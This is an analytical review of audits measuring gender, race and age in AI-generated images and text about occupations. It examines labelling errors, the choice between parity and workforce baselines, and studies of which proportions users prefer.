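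Small changes of wording also had large effects on some models. When prompted for a "corporate portrait" of a surgeon, FLUX.1-dev produced men 67% of the time, compared with 5% for a "beautiful portrait". Another downloadable model, Qwen-Image, produced only men under both wordings. An audit that uses a single phrasing may therefore be accurate for one model and misleading for another.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from two generators with Finnish labour statistics. Ideogram's pictures were 98% women in jobs where women are more than 90% of the workforce, 65% in jobs where they are 60–90%, and 48% in balanced jobs, all within the real range for each group. DALL-E 3's figures for the same groups were 47%, 9% and 3%, although another audit of DALL-E 3 found mostly women. Ideogram's results show that a generator can follow the broad pattern of a workforce without a strong male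 default, but the ranges are too wide to show whether it was accurate for any particular job.

Midjourney, another popular generator, mostly depicted men in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated pictures and videos released for research. Midjourney showed a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, most of which are majority-female in the United States. Prompts that described a job without naming it produced somewhat more women. The collection does not record which version of Midjourney made the pictures, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the current one.

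### How a picture gets a gender label

Generated people have no recorded gender, so every figure cited so far depends on a person or a program assigning one. Human labellers judge from the whole picture, including hair, clothes and build. They are slow and expensive, so large audits usually rely on software.

Typical software first finds the face in a picture and crops it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, with similar faces getting similar lists. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of real people uses the list to label the face "man" or "woman". Most such classifiers have only these two labels, so they assign one even when a face is ambiguous.

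*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes a simpler method used by Bianchi and colleagues. They averaged the numerical descriptions of real faces in each category, such as men or women, then gave each generated face the label of the category with the nearest average. The descriptions came from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also uses to interpret prompts, so a stereotype in CLIP could influence both the picture and its label.

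AlDahoul and colleagues trained their own classifier, which identified gender correctly in 94% of real photographs and in 100% of pictures that a later version of Stable Diffusion had made from prompts containing "male" or "female". The test on generated pictures is easier than real use, because a prompt that names a gender tends to produce an obvious example of it, while a prompt for a nurse may produce someone in a cap and mask. The classifier was less accurate on race, choosing correctly among six categories for 78% of real photographs and 88% of generated ones.

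Errors do not affect all occupations equally. If *w* is the true share of women in a set of pictures, then

share labelled as women = w · (1 − e_w) + (1 − w) · e_m

where e_w is the proportion of women the program labels as men and e_m is the proportion of men it labels as women. Suppose that a program mislabels 40% of women and no men. For firefighters who are 2% women, it will report 1.2%, and nobody will notice. For nurses who are all women, it will report 60%.

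### The disputed nurses

Something similar may have happened in Gupta and Brown's audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion. They labelled the 8,000 pictures with DeepFace, a free face-analysis program. It classified 76.4% of the people as men. Even in ten occupations that employ mostly women, or historically have, it classified 57.6% as men.

Their figures for nurses conflict with those of other audits. DeepFace labelled 40% of their nurses from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a version released in 2023, as men. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 images of nurses with SDXL, and their classifier labelled 0.7% as men. *Beyond the Prompt* reports no men among 500 SDXL nurses sorted by eye, and none among 2,500 nurses from five other models.

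| SDXL prompt | Women according to AlDahoul and colleagues (%) | Women according to Gupta and Brown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.0 | 2 |
| Programmer | 0.6 | 3 |
| Cleaner | 10.1 | 9 |
| Nurse | 99.3 | 60 |

The two sets of labels agree on three occupations that SDXL draws mostly as men and disagree on the one it draws as women. A program that often mistakes women for men would produce this pattern. Pilots fit the pattern less well, since DeepFace labelled more than a tenth of them as women and the other classifier labelled 0.5% as women.

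The similarity between models is also suspicious. DeepFace classified between 35% and 42% of nurses as men in all four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 35% in a small sample from GPT Image 1, even though the Stable Diffusion versions differ widely on other occupations. By contrast, the crowd workers who labelled pictures for Naik and Nushi saw almost only women among the nurses from the first version of Stable Diffusion.

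Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by having one of them look at 50 randomly chosen pictures, and that person agreed with 48 of its labels. But with 20 occupations in the study, a random 50 would include only two or three nurses, so the check could easily have missed a problem that affected only nurses.

DeepFace does not always fail in this way. Balestri used it too, and it labelled 99% of the people that Gemini drew for "a person" as women, which would be impossible if it mistook 40% of all women for men. The problem is probably the combination of DeepFace and Gupta and Brown's pictures. They generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height that SDXL is designed for, and some of their prompts asked for a workplace scene, where the face is smaller. They also used a setting that lets DeepFace return a label even when it can't find a face. By contrast, AlDahoul and colleagues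 asked for close-up headshots, and the portraits in *Beyond the Prompt* had four times the area.

Different prompts and image sizes may also have changed whom SDXL drew, in which case some of the nurses counted as male did look like men. Gupta and Brown have published their code but not the pictures, so someone would have to generate the nurses again and look at them to find out.

Their broader finding, that men predominate in these pictures, holds if DeepFace was wrong only about nurses. Relabelling all 400 nurses as women would reduce the male share in the ten occupations from 57.6% to 53.7%. But if DeepFace labelled 40% of the women as men across all ten occupations, the true share of women would be about 71% (42.4 / 0.6), not far below the workforce average of 81%, and the finding would be false. The check of 50 pictures is some evidence against such a widespread error, because it found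 two disagreements where that error should have produced about seven.

There is also independent evidence that SDXL draws men in some jobs held mainly by women. AlDahoul and colleagues found that only 35% of the teachers it drew were women, compared with 74% of American elementary teachers.

Comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because a similar labelling error in every version would largely cancel out. DeepFace labelled 77% of the people as men in the two oldest versions, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This newest version depicted more teachers and social workers as women than SDXL did, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

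### People with no occupation

Results for a prompt such as "a person" can be compared with the general population, so there is no need to choose a workforce as the baseline. Across the four such prompts in Balestri's February 2026 audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 93.7% women and GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men. About half of all people are women, so both results are far from the base rate, in opposite directions.

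The two models' results on race were nearly identical. DeepFace classified 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It found no Black people among Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 38 among GPT's. White people are a minority of the world's population and far less than 96% of the American population, so neither baseline would justify the result. Balestri reports no human check of the labels, and such classifiers are weakest on race.

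Balestri also measured skin colour from the pixels, after correcting for lighting, and sorted it into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from palest to darkest. For "a person", 94% of GPT's pictures fell into the two palest types, but only 28% of Gemini's did. The people labelled "white" therefore differed visibly in skin colour between the two models. Make-up may explain part of the difference, because Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush or warm-toned cosmetics, which darken the measured colour.

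SDXL, an older model, produced more varied pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to generate 10,000 pictures of "a person" and classified 47% as white and 33% as Black. But 88% of its pictures of security guards showed Black people and 81% of its pictures of accountants showed white people, so a user who asked for either would usually have seen the stereotype.

### One person or several

Most audits test only pictures of one person at a time. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, also tested pictures of groups. They based 25 prompts on lecture topics from software engineering courses at American universities and ran each prompt ten times on each of two models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two people labelled the 500 pictures.

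When GPT Image 2 drew someone alone, the person was a man 93% of the time (125 of 134). All nine women came from prompts about user interfaces. Prompts about programming, debugging, testing, databases and AI produced 114 men and no women. In pictures of several people, the share of men was 52%.

The contrast was much weaker for Imagen 4, where men made up 76% of lone figures and 64% of people in groups. Even that gap exaggerates the difference, because the labellers could not assign a gender to many people in the group scenes. Among people with a gender label, the shares were 83% and 76%.

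Skin tone followed a similar pattern. GPT Image 2 gave light skin to 84% of its lone figures, and Imagen 4 to 95%. In the group scenes, 91% of the people GPT Image 2 drew were in groups with mixed skin tones, compared with 44% for Imagen 4. Entezami and colleagues write that both models tend strongly towards mixed groups, but their counts support this only for GPT Image 2.

The lone figures and the groups mostly came from different prompts, such as "a software engineer debugging a project" and "an agile team in a software engineering company". What the prompts described may therefore explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would compare images of one programmer with images of four programmers doing the same work.

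The group images also show that a more varied result can be further from the real proportions. About 74% of American bachelor's students in computer science are men. GPT Image 2 exaggerates that majority when it draws one person and understates it when it draws several. Imagen 4's groups, at 76% men, nearly match it. OpenAI has already released a successor to GPT Image 2, a 2026 model, so these figures may not describe what OpenAI's users see now.

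### When the same gap gets different verdicts

Audits using human or automatic labels have found that most generators make male-dominated jobs look even more male and draw nurses almost entirely as women. These findings do not depend on DeepFace or on any one company's software. The male default is common, but Gen-4, Ideogram and FLUX.1-dev are exceptions. Estimates of its size are less certain, especially for jobs that employ mostly women.

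Whether a gap is a fault depends on the target, and so does the ranking in the 13-model audit. Contreras scored the models by their closeness to an equal split, which put Nova Canvas first and Titan second. Scoring the same pictures by their closeness to the American workforce puts Titan first, although it refused nine of the prompts, and Nova Canvas sixth. The distances from the workforce figures, added up across the three groups of jobs, are 19 points for Titan, 22 for Imagen 4 and 43 for Nova Canvas.

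Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of its pictures of male-typed jobs, where the real share is 81%, and in 37.5% of its pictures of female-typed jobs, where the real share is 17%. Both figures are closer to 50% than the real shares are, so they count as improvements under the parity target but as errors under the proportional target. Recraft V3 ranks last under both targets, so a buyer could reject it without choosing between them. Choosing between Nova Canvas and Titan requires a reason to prefer one target, which testing more pictures would not provide.

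## What language models do when they invent workers

In an image audit, the auditor names an occupation and counts the men and women in the pictures. With a language model, the auditor can also name a gender and record which occupation the model supplies. Text can also include traits that a picture rarely shows, such as salary and work experience, and official statistics cover some of these.

### Asking GPT-2 for a job

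In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They had it complete sentences beginning "The woman works as a" or "The man works as a". Other prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, or used a first name. They extracted the job titles from 396,000 completions and compared the most common ones with US labour statistics for 2019.

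GPT-2 put women in fewer kinds of job than men. Eight occupations covered half of its answers for women, compared with 16 for men. It made 14% of the women waitresses and 11% nurses, although only about 4% of American women are nurses. Its five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of the women it described, compared with 17% for the top five in the real workforce. The equivalent figures for men were 24% and 14%.

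The same completions look less stereotyped when grouped by job. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of American workers are women, GPT-2 overstated the share of women by 8.7 percentage points on average. In jobs that are more than three-quarters female, it understated their share by 6.5 points. This result is compatible with the earlier one because a job's gender split does not depend on how many people do it. Suppose that 4% of women and 0.5% of men are nurses, and that a model makes nurses of 12% of women and 1.5% of men. If there are as many women as men, nurses are 89% female in both cases, but the model has produced three times as many nurses as there really are.

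Kirk and colleagues could not have detected a male default, because they sent equal numbers of prompts about men and women and then rescaled the results to match the American workforce. To explain the pull towards parity, they suggest that people write more about exceptional cases, such as male secretaries and female plumbers, so the training text overstates how common these are. They conclude that a model should certainly not worsen occupational segregation, but that it is less clear whether it should reflect or correct existing segregation.

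### Matching what people believe

Even when a model's output does not match the actual workforce, it may match what people believe about the workforce. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They wrote 15 such sentences, swapped the pronouns and the order of the occupations, and ran each version three times. The models were 6.8 times as likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she" as when it was "he". When names made the answer clear, as with "Mary, the doctor", the models answered correctly at least 97% of the time, even when the correct answer went against the stereotype.

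The researchers then compared the models' choices with two rankings of the occupations, one based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed and the other on American labour statistics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics, which corresponds to agreement on about 84% and 75% of pairs. For "she", it was 0.49 with the ratings and 0.46 with the statistics, a difference too small to show much. The ratings also had an advantage, because the researchers had used them to choose the occupations.

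Kotek and colleagues reject the defence that such models merely reflect society. They argue that historical barriers kept women out of many professions, so repeating the resulting proportions helps perpetuate them. This objection would apply even to a model that matched the workforce exactly.

### Scoring equality and accuracy separately

*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) scores ten models separately on normative and descriptive bias. The models predict missing words. The researchers took sentences that paired an occupation with a gendered word such as "she" or "the uncle", hid the gendered word, and averaged the probabilities that each model gave to the male and female options.

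The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's split between men and women is balanced, with each making up 45% to 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the same category (mostly women, mostly men or balanced) as the national statistics do. For example, an imaginary country might have ten occupations, of which four are mostly female, four mostly male and two balanced.

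| What the model does | Normative score | Descriptive score |
|---|---|---|
| Puts every occupation in its real category | 20 | 100 |
| Balances every occupation | 100 | 20 |
| Makes every occupation mostly female | 0 | 40 |

A model can score 100 on both only if every occupation in the country is balanced. But a model can do badly on both, and the last row shows how a model can earn a respectable descriptive score without distinguishing between occupations.

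This seems to have happened with RoBERTa-large, one of the English models. Against British statistics it scored 0.00 on the normative measure and 34.56 on the descriptive one, with all 34.56 points coming from occupations held mostly by women. The most likely explanation is that it favoured female words for every occupation and was right about the third of them that are mostly female. Touileb and colleagues describe the English and Norwegian models as better at identifying female-dominated occupations, which overstates RoBERTa's ability.

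The descriptive score also does not measure amplification. An occupation that is 60% female counts as a match whether the model makes it 56% or 100% female. A model that always gives workers the majority gender of their occupation could therefore score very well.

### Four models and 41 occupations

The audit by van der Linden and colleagues shows how extreme modal output can be in text. They asked GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and the French model Mistral-medium to "generate a profile" for workers in 41 occupations "in the United States". Naming the country removed one common doubt about the baseline, which is whose workforce the profiles should be compared with. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles, but its stated sample sizes (10,000 per occupation for three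 models and 1,000 for DeepSeek) add up to about 1.27 million.

In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini gave 89%. Gemini still exceeded 90% in 20 of the 41 occupations. Gender entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split, averaged 0.66 bits in the real occupations, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral.

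The order of the fields may contribute. If a model generates the name before the gender, the name largely determines the gender, so repeatedly using the same few first names would be enough to produce one gender almost every time.

In 137 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (84%), the invented workers had the same majority gender as the real ones. Of the 27 reversals, 20 turned a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs invented by each of the four models. Three of the four also made most chemists and doctors women. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more male than in reality.

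Gemini produced ten of the reversals. It made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, when the real shares are 20% and 15%. Both results are overcorrections whether the target is parity or the real proportions.

The raw shares are a better guide than the curves fitted to them. At a typical occupation, the curve for all four models combined puts women 6.1 points below their real share, but the separate curves for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek put them 7 to 11 points above it. Gemini's curve ranges from slightly above the real share to 7.6 points below it, depending on how much weight the fitting method gives to unusual occupations.

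### Overcorrecting one trait and stereotyping another

Gemini also made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. All four models put the Hispanic share of housekeepers roughly 48 points above the real one. Across occupations, Gemini's racial variety was close to that of the workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits compared with 1.32. But Van der Linden and colleagues estimate that Gemini put white workers 44 points below their real share in a typical occupation, a larger shortfall than in any other model.

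Part of the white shortfall comes from labelling. American statistics can count the same worker as both Hispanic and white, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. Averaged over all models and occupations, the white share was 31 percentage points too low, the Black share 9 too low, the Hispanic share 17 too high and the Asian share 12 too high. These errors add up to −11 points, roughly the double counting that the models left out. If all of that double counting came from the white share, the real shortfall would be about 20 points. Labelling does not explain extreme cases such as Mistral's biologists, whose Asian share was 87 points too high.

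The researchers attribute Gemini's reversals to tuning for diversity. Their evidence is indirect, since they cite Google's 2024 explanation of the failures of Gemini's *image* generator. But if tuning was the cause, it must have affected some occupations more than others. Raising software developers from 20% to 85% women takes an increase of about 3.1 in log-odds. The same increase in every occupation would have turned one that is 36% female, the median in this study, into one that is 93% female. Gemini's fitted curves put such an occupation at no more than about 37%.

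A selective change can easily overcorrect one trait and miss another. Training that alters how often a model makes a software developer a woman need not affect how often it makes a housekeeper Hispanic. Model developers may have concentrated on women in prestigious professions, where critics had complained most often, or they may have tried to change the housekeepers too and failed. The output does not show which happened, because a push of 3.1 in the other direction would reduce a Hispanic share of 99.9% only to about 98%.

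Modal output also makes moderate corrections difficult. If a model makes virtually every chef a man, a small adjustment towards women has almost no visible effect. A larger one can make nearly every chef a woman, without the share of women ever settling at 23%.

### Equal salaries

Because the profiles included salaries, van der Linden and colleagues also looked for a gender pay gap within each occupation. The median gap was $7,592 in favour of men in the official figures and zero in three of the four models. For Gemini, the paper's text gives $750, but its chart caption gives zero for all four models. Male software developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones in the official data, but three models gave both groups identical salaries.

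The comparison covers between 11 and 24 of the 41 occupations, depending on the model. Official earnings by gender were available for only 25, and an occupation was included only if the model had invented both men and women in it.

Equal pay may have the same cause as the uniform genders, rather than being another correction. If a model writes $120,000 for almost every software developer, the men and women it invents will earn about the same even if nobody trained it to close the gap. Someone who wants fiction to show a fairer workplace will welcome the result whatever its cause. But a company that used these profiles as stand-ins for real customers would wrongly conclude that men and women in the same job have the same income.

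The typical salary for chief executives was 132% above the official figure in GPT-4's profiles and 1,425% above it in Gemini's. Gemini therefore seems to be depicting the heads of very large companies. If so, the share of women among all American chief executives is the wrong baseline for its output.

### Stories with more women

Studies of model-written fiction also find that models overrepresent women, often by a wider margin. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, and repeated each request 75 times. They inferred gender from the names. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only 5. On average, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the American figure, depending on the model.

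OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the ten, fell short by 19 points. Yet the image generator OpenAI added to GPT-4o drew mostly men in the company's own tests. A user could therefore get mostly female characters in ChatGPT's stories and mostly male ones in its pictures.

The *order* of the occupations, from most male to most female, remained conventional. For all ten models it agreed better with people's ratings than with labour statistics, as Kotek and colleagues had found. The difference was sometimes small, as with GPT-4o (a tau of 0.57 against 0.54). Some of the ratings' advantage may come from their extra detail, because they distinguish occupations such as "writer" and "author" that the official figures put in one category.

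Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers. They cite GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training text.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the model as it stood after each stage of training. The study collected 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14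 times as high after final training on tasks with checkable results. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises a 20% share of women to 44%, but a 2% share to only 6%. Mechanics and carpenters therefore stayed overwhelmingly male, while women exceeded their real share in most other jobs.

Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 already showed a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all of 84 occupations before that stage. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since it listed gender and ethnicity among the details to fill in. By contrast, *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that an earlier OLMo model, before post-training, closely followed the proportions in its training text and showed even fewer women than that text did. Gadhia and colleagues also could not trace the later increase to the example answers, where female words outnumbered male ones by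 only 7.7% and most mentions of the chosen occupations were associated with men.

In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of career essays, the prompt supplied the gender and the model chose the job, as in the GPT-2 study. Its results therefore don't contradict the surplus of women. With a neutral prompt, the model assigned stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of its subjects, with about the same rate for men and women. This removes the difference between the genders, but it also makes female-typed work almost disappear.

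### How the invented people differ

A model can invent equal numbers of men and women and still describe them unequally. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3's fiction described female characters mainly by their appearance and linked male characters with power. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT's recommendation letters more often called women kind or pleasant to work with, and men experts or standouts.

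The pattern persists in newer stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from matched prompts for daughters and sons. Stories for sons had more agency (traits such as independence and leadership) and less communion (warmth and care for others).

In CVs the difference can be much subtler. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had five models write German CVs from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, such as *Beraterin* (female consultant). A simple word-counting classifier could still reliably identify which CVs had originally carried a woman's name, using slight differences in the models' choice of formally neutral synonyms.

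Both studies gave the models the same information about men and women, so they needed no workforce statistics to find a difference. Age is unusual because the models' output can also be compared with real workforce data. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found no systematic age difference between men and women in the American workforce. They then had ChatGPT write CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names. *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, in Science News, gives the number of CVs as about 17,300 for each gender. Dylan Walsh reports for the University of California that the women were 1.6 years younger on average. They also had less work experience. When ChatGPT scored the CVs, it rated older men more highly.

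The census does not publish age by gender for each occupation, so a gap of that size may be real in some of the 54 occupations. But the workforce figures do not support a gap that large as an average across occupations. Someone who wants output to match reality and someone who wants men and women to appear as equals would both have reason to remove the gap.

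## What a person who asks for "a doctor" is asking for

The prompt "a doctor" might come from a hospital that needs a symbol for a door, a film-maker filling a ward with extras, or a teacher making a careers poster. These users want different pictures, and they could reasonably disagree about whether a generator that always drew men had done anything wrong. We can't learn what a user meant from the audits, because they count what models return.

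### Four readings of one prompt

Hutchinson and colleagues note that a picture of a cat, like the word "cat", can stand for cats in general or for one particular cat. A request for "a doctor" has at least four readings. The user may want a typical doctor, whom viewers will recognise at once. They may want one picked at random from all real doctors. They may accept anyone who looks like a doctor. Or they may want a role model, in a picture meant to influence who imagines becoming a doctor.

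Suppose that 60% of a country's doctors are men.

| Reading | A request that fits it | What 100 pictures should show |
|---|---|---|
| Typical instance | A symbol for a hospital door | 100 men, if gender is part of the type |
| Random draw | Extras for a realistic hospital film | About 60 men and 40 women |
| Any acceptable instance | Decoration for an article about flu | Any split |
| Model to look up to | A careers poster for a girls' school | Mostly or only women |

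A generator that always draws a man is accurate if "a doctor" means a typical doctor, but badly wrong if it means a doctor picked at random, because it leaves out the 40 in every 100 doctors who are women. Picking at random would fail a user who wanted the majority type 40 times in 100. The two readings conflict little when an occupation is very uneven. If 98% of its workers are men, showing only men is off by two percentage points. The conflict is greatest when the real split is nearly even, but the typical reading is also least convincing there, since a 51% majority hardly makes men the typical doctors.

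Adding more traits also weakens the idea of a typical doctor. Suppose that 60% of doctors are men, 60% are over 45 and 60% belong to the country's largest ethnic group, and that these traits are independent. Only about 22% of doctors (0.6³) have all three. A generator that always combined them would draw a "typical" doctor who differs from most doctors in at least one of these traits.

A picture may be recognisable whatever the gender of the person in it. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 17 people in the United States described the picture they expected for prompts such as "a scientist". They concentrated on clothing, posture, facial expression and background, and rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. One participant, thinking of his roommate, a physics student, described a white coat, huge glasses and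 a look of concentration. He called the scientist "he" throughout, so gender was part of his mental picture, but nothing suggests that he would have rejected a woman in the same coat and glasses.

If most users will accept any doctor, they have no complaint about a model that always draws the doctor as a man. Someone who objects to the pattern then needs a reason other than the request, such as the pattern's effect on people who see the pictures.

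### One picture cannot be proportional

In the proportional sense, "accurate" describes a set of pictures, or the probability with which the generator draws each kind of person. It can't describe a single portrait of a doctor, because one portrait can't be 40% female.

Small sets often fail to match proportions too, since a generator that draws women 10% of the time will often return only men by chance. If an app returns four pictures at a time, its developer could guarantee at least one woman in every set. Each set would then have the variety that Hutchinson and colleagues wanted, because it covers both genders, but women would be at least 25% of the people shown instead of 10%.

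When a picture shows several people, they can vary within that picture as well as across many pictures. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) therefore measures variety within each picture separately from balance across many. It tests an existing method that pushes everyone in a picture towards the same demographic group. With FLUX.1-dev, the method cut racial imbalance across all the pictures from 0.75 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is an even split. But variety within pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A generator using this method can show nurses of every race over thousands of requests while giving each user a group of nurses who look alike.

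### Requests that facts can settle

Some prompts name a real group whose members are on record. The crew of Apollo 11 was three men, so a picture of the crew that includes a woman is wrong, and this can be judged from that picture alone. The standard here is demographic factuality, which means that the people depicted match the known make-up of a specific real group. A picture of "a doctor" cannot be wrong in this way, because real doctors include men and women of every ethnicity.

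Google made a similar distinction after Gemini's failure with the wartime soldiers. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, wrote that people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see a range of people. But he said a prompt for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get a response that accurately reflects the request.

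The two exceptions have different grounds, since the user's words specify the teacher's race, while historical facts determine who took part in an event. A prompt's grammar does not show whether it is historical. "A German soldier in 1943" is as indefinite as "a doctor", but it refers to one army at one time, whose make-up historians know well. Raghavan's rule for generic prompts also leaves the main dispute open, because a range could mean eight men and two women or five of each.

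### What 719 Americans chose

Richter and colleagues tested which proportions people consider appropriate. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 719 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many firefighters out of ten are men. Six concerned the gender split among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on subjects such as depression, disguised the study's purpose.

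Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one of the six categories and chose the most appropriate. Each image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten. About 120 people judged each category. Half saw the number of women rise from image to image, and half saw it fall.

Across all categories, 26% of participants chose exactly the split they believed to be real. Only 5% chose an equal split although they believed the real one was unequal, and 12% made the real majority a minority, which is the over-representation target. Another 14% chose ten people of the majority gender although they believed the group was mixed. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted typical examples rather than a reflection of the whole group.

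The answers varied by category. The table compares each participant's choice with that participant's own estimate.

| Category | Average estimate of men (%) | Same split as estimated (%) | Smaller majority (%) | Equal split (%) | Majority outnumbered (%) | Larger majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80 | 18 | 43 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Nurse | 24 | 26 | 29 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Terrorist | 85 | 24 | 23 | 3 | 13 | 32 |
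| Kindergartner | 21 | 30 | 21 | 3 | 8 | 33 |
| Thief | 73 | 26 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 31 |
| Firefighter | 82 | 32 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 37 |

The rows do not reach 100% because they leave out people who estimated an equal split or named the wrong majority.

Richter and colleagues conclude that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it. They regard 26% as a minimum, because participants had to remember one answer out of 15 to match their own estimate. Two-thirds of the people who chose a larger or smaller majority missed their estimate by ten points, the smallest possible miss. If all of them were trying to match it, support for the proportional target would be about 60%. But some people may have matched their estimate by coincidence, so 26% is not a strict minimum.

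Forgetting cannot explain the answers about CEOs. It should produce errors in both directions, but 43% of participants chose a smaller male majority than they had estimated and only 12% chose a larger one. Another 21% chose an equal split or a female majority, so 64% in total wanted fewer men than they believed there are. The paper's title contrasts "real" with "idealized" proportions, which leaves out the most common choice for CEOs, a proportion between the participant's estimate and parity.

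For firefighters, however, 37% of participants chose a larger male majority than they had estimated, while 28% chose fewer men. So participants did not want more equality in every job. They may have cared more about who appears in powerful jobs, but half also wanted a smaller female majority among nurses. The study's six categories are too few to isolate the reason.

Participants' estimates of reality mattered most, while their gender and their scores on a scale of sexist attitudes made little difference. After allowing for whether a category was mostly male and whether people viewed it as morally bad, someone whose estimate was ten points higher chose a share about 4.5 points higher. If people had strictly followed the proportional target, the difference would have been ten points, although memory lapses would lower that figure.

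### Asking the question differently

Support for parity is much higher when people choose between general policies. In the third experiment of *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 525 Americans chose a rule for how image generators should depict men and women in different professions. Of these, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32.4% equal numbers, 4% more women than men, and 1.3% exaggerated differences. The remaining 18.3% said it doesn't matter, an answer Richter and colleagues did not offer.

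The answer options probably explain much of the difference between 32% and 5%. In the study by Richter and colleagues, a person who thought that three or four CEOs in ten should be women could choose that proportion. In the other study, the same person had to choose between "accurate" and "equal". Participants in that study had also just used a simulated image generator, which showed two-thirds of them images that either included men and women equally often or reversed the usual stereotypes. Most women who had seen only pictures of objects chose accurate proportions, but among women who had seen the equal or reversed images, the preference shifted to equal numbers. Men's choices did not shift significantly.

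Preferences between actual pictures are close to evenly divided. Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, then asked 17 participants to compare the original and refined pictures. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the refined pictures 47% of the time and the originals 43%, a difference of six comparisons, and were undecided in the rest. These preferences are weak evidence of how participants wanted gender or race depicted, because the rewriting often changed the setting but not the main person. "A dietitian" still produced only women, now in more public surroundings, and "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a concert.

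Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön ran a cleaner test of their own method, which alters each person in a group separately, with equal chances for each combination of two genders and four racial categories. They showed 65 people pairs of pictures with the same caption and the same starting noise, without saying which method had made which. In the comparison with the unaltered generator, people judged the altered picture more diverse 88.5% of the time, but preferred it only 47.4% of the time. That comparison had about 130 judgements, so the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 56%.

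Most raters therefore noticed the added diversity, but on balance they neither liked nor disliked it. This could mean that nearly everyone was indifferent, or that two groups with opposite tastes cancelled each other out. *POET* (2025), a study of a tool that automatically widens the range of generated images, gives some support to the second explanation, because its participants differed considerably in how much variety they wanted, depending on their unstated ideas of how things ought to be.

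### From what users prefer to what models should do

Preferences are good evidence of what an incomplete request means. If nearly everyone who typed "a doctor" wanted a random draw, a generator that always returned the majority type would not give them what they meant. Richter and colleagues add that a system whose pictures depart from its users' standards may shift those standards without their noticing. They accept that developers may still choose an ideal over users' preferences, but say that developers who do so should make this value judgement openly.

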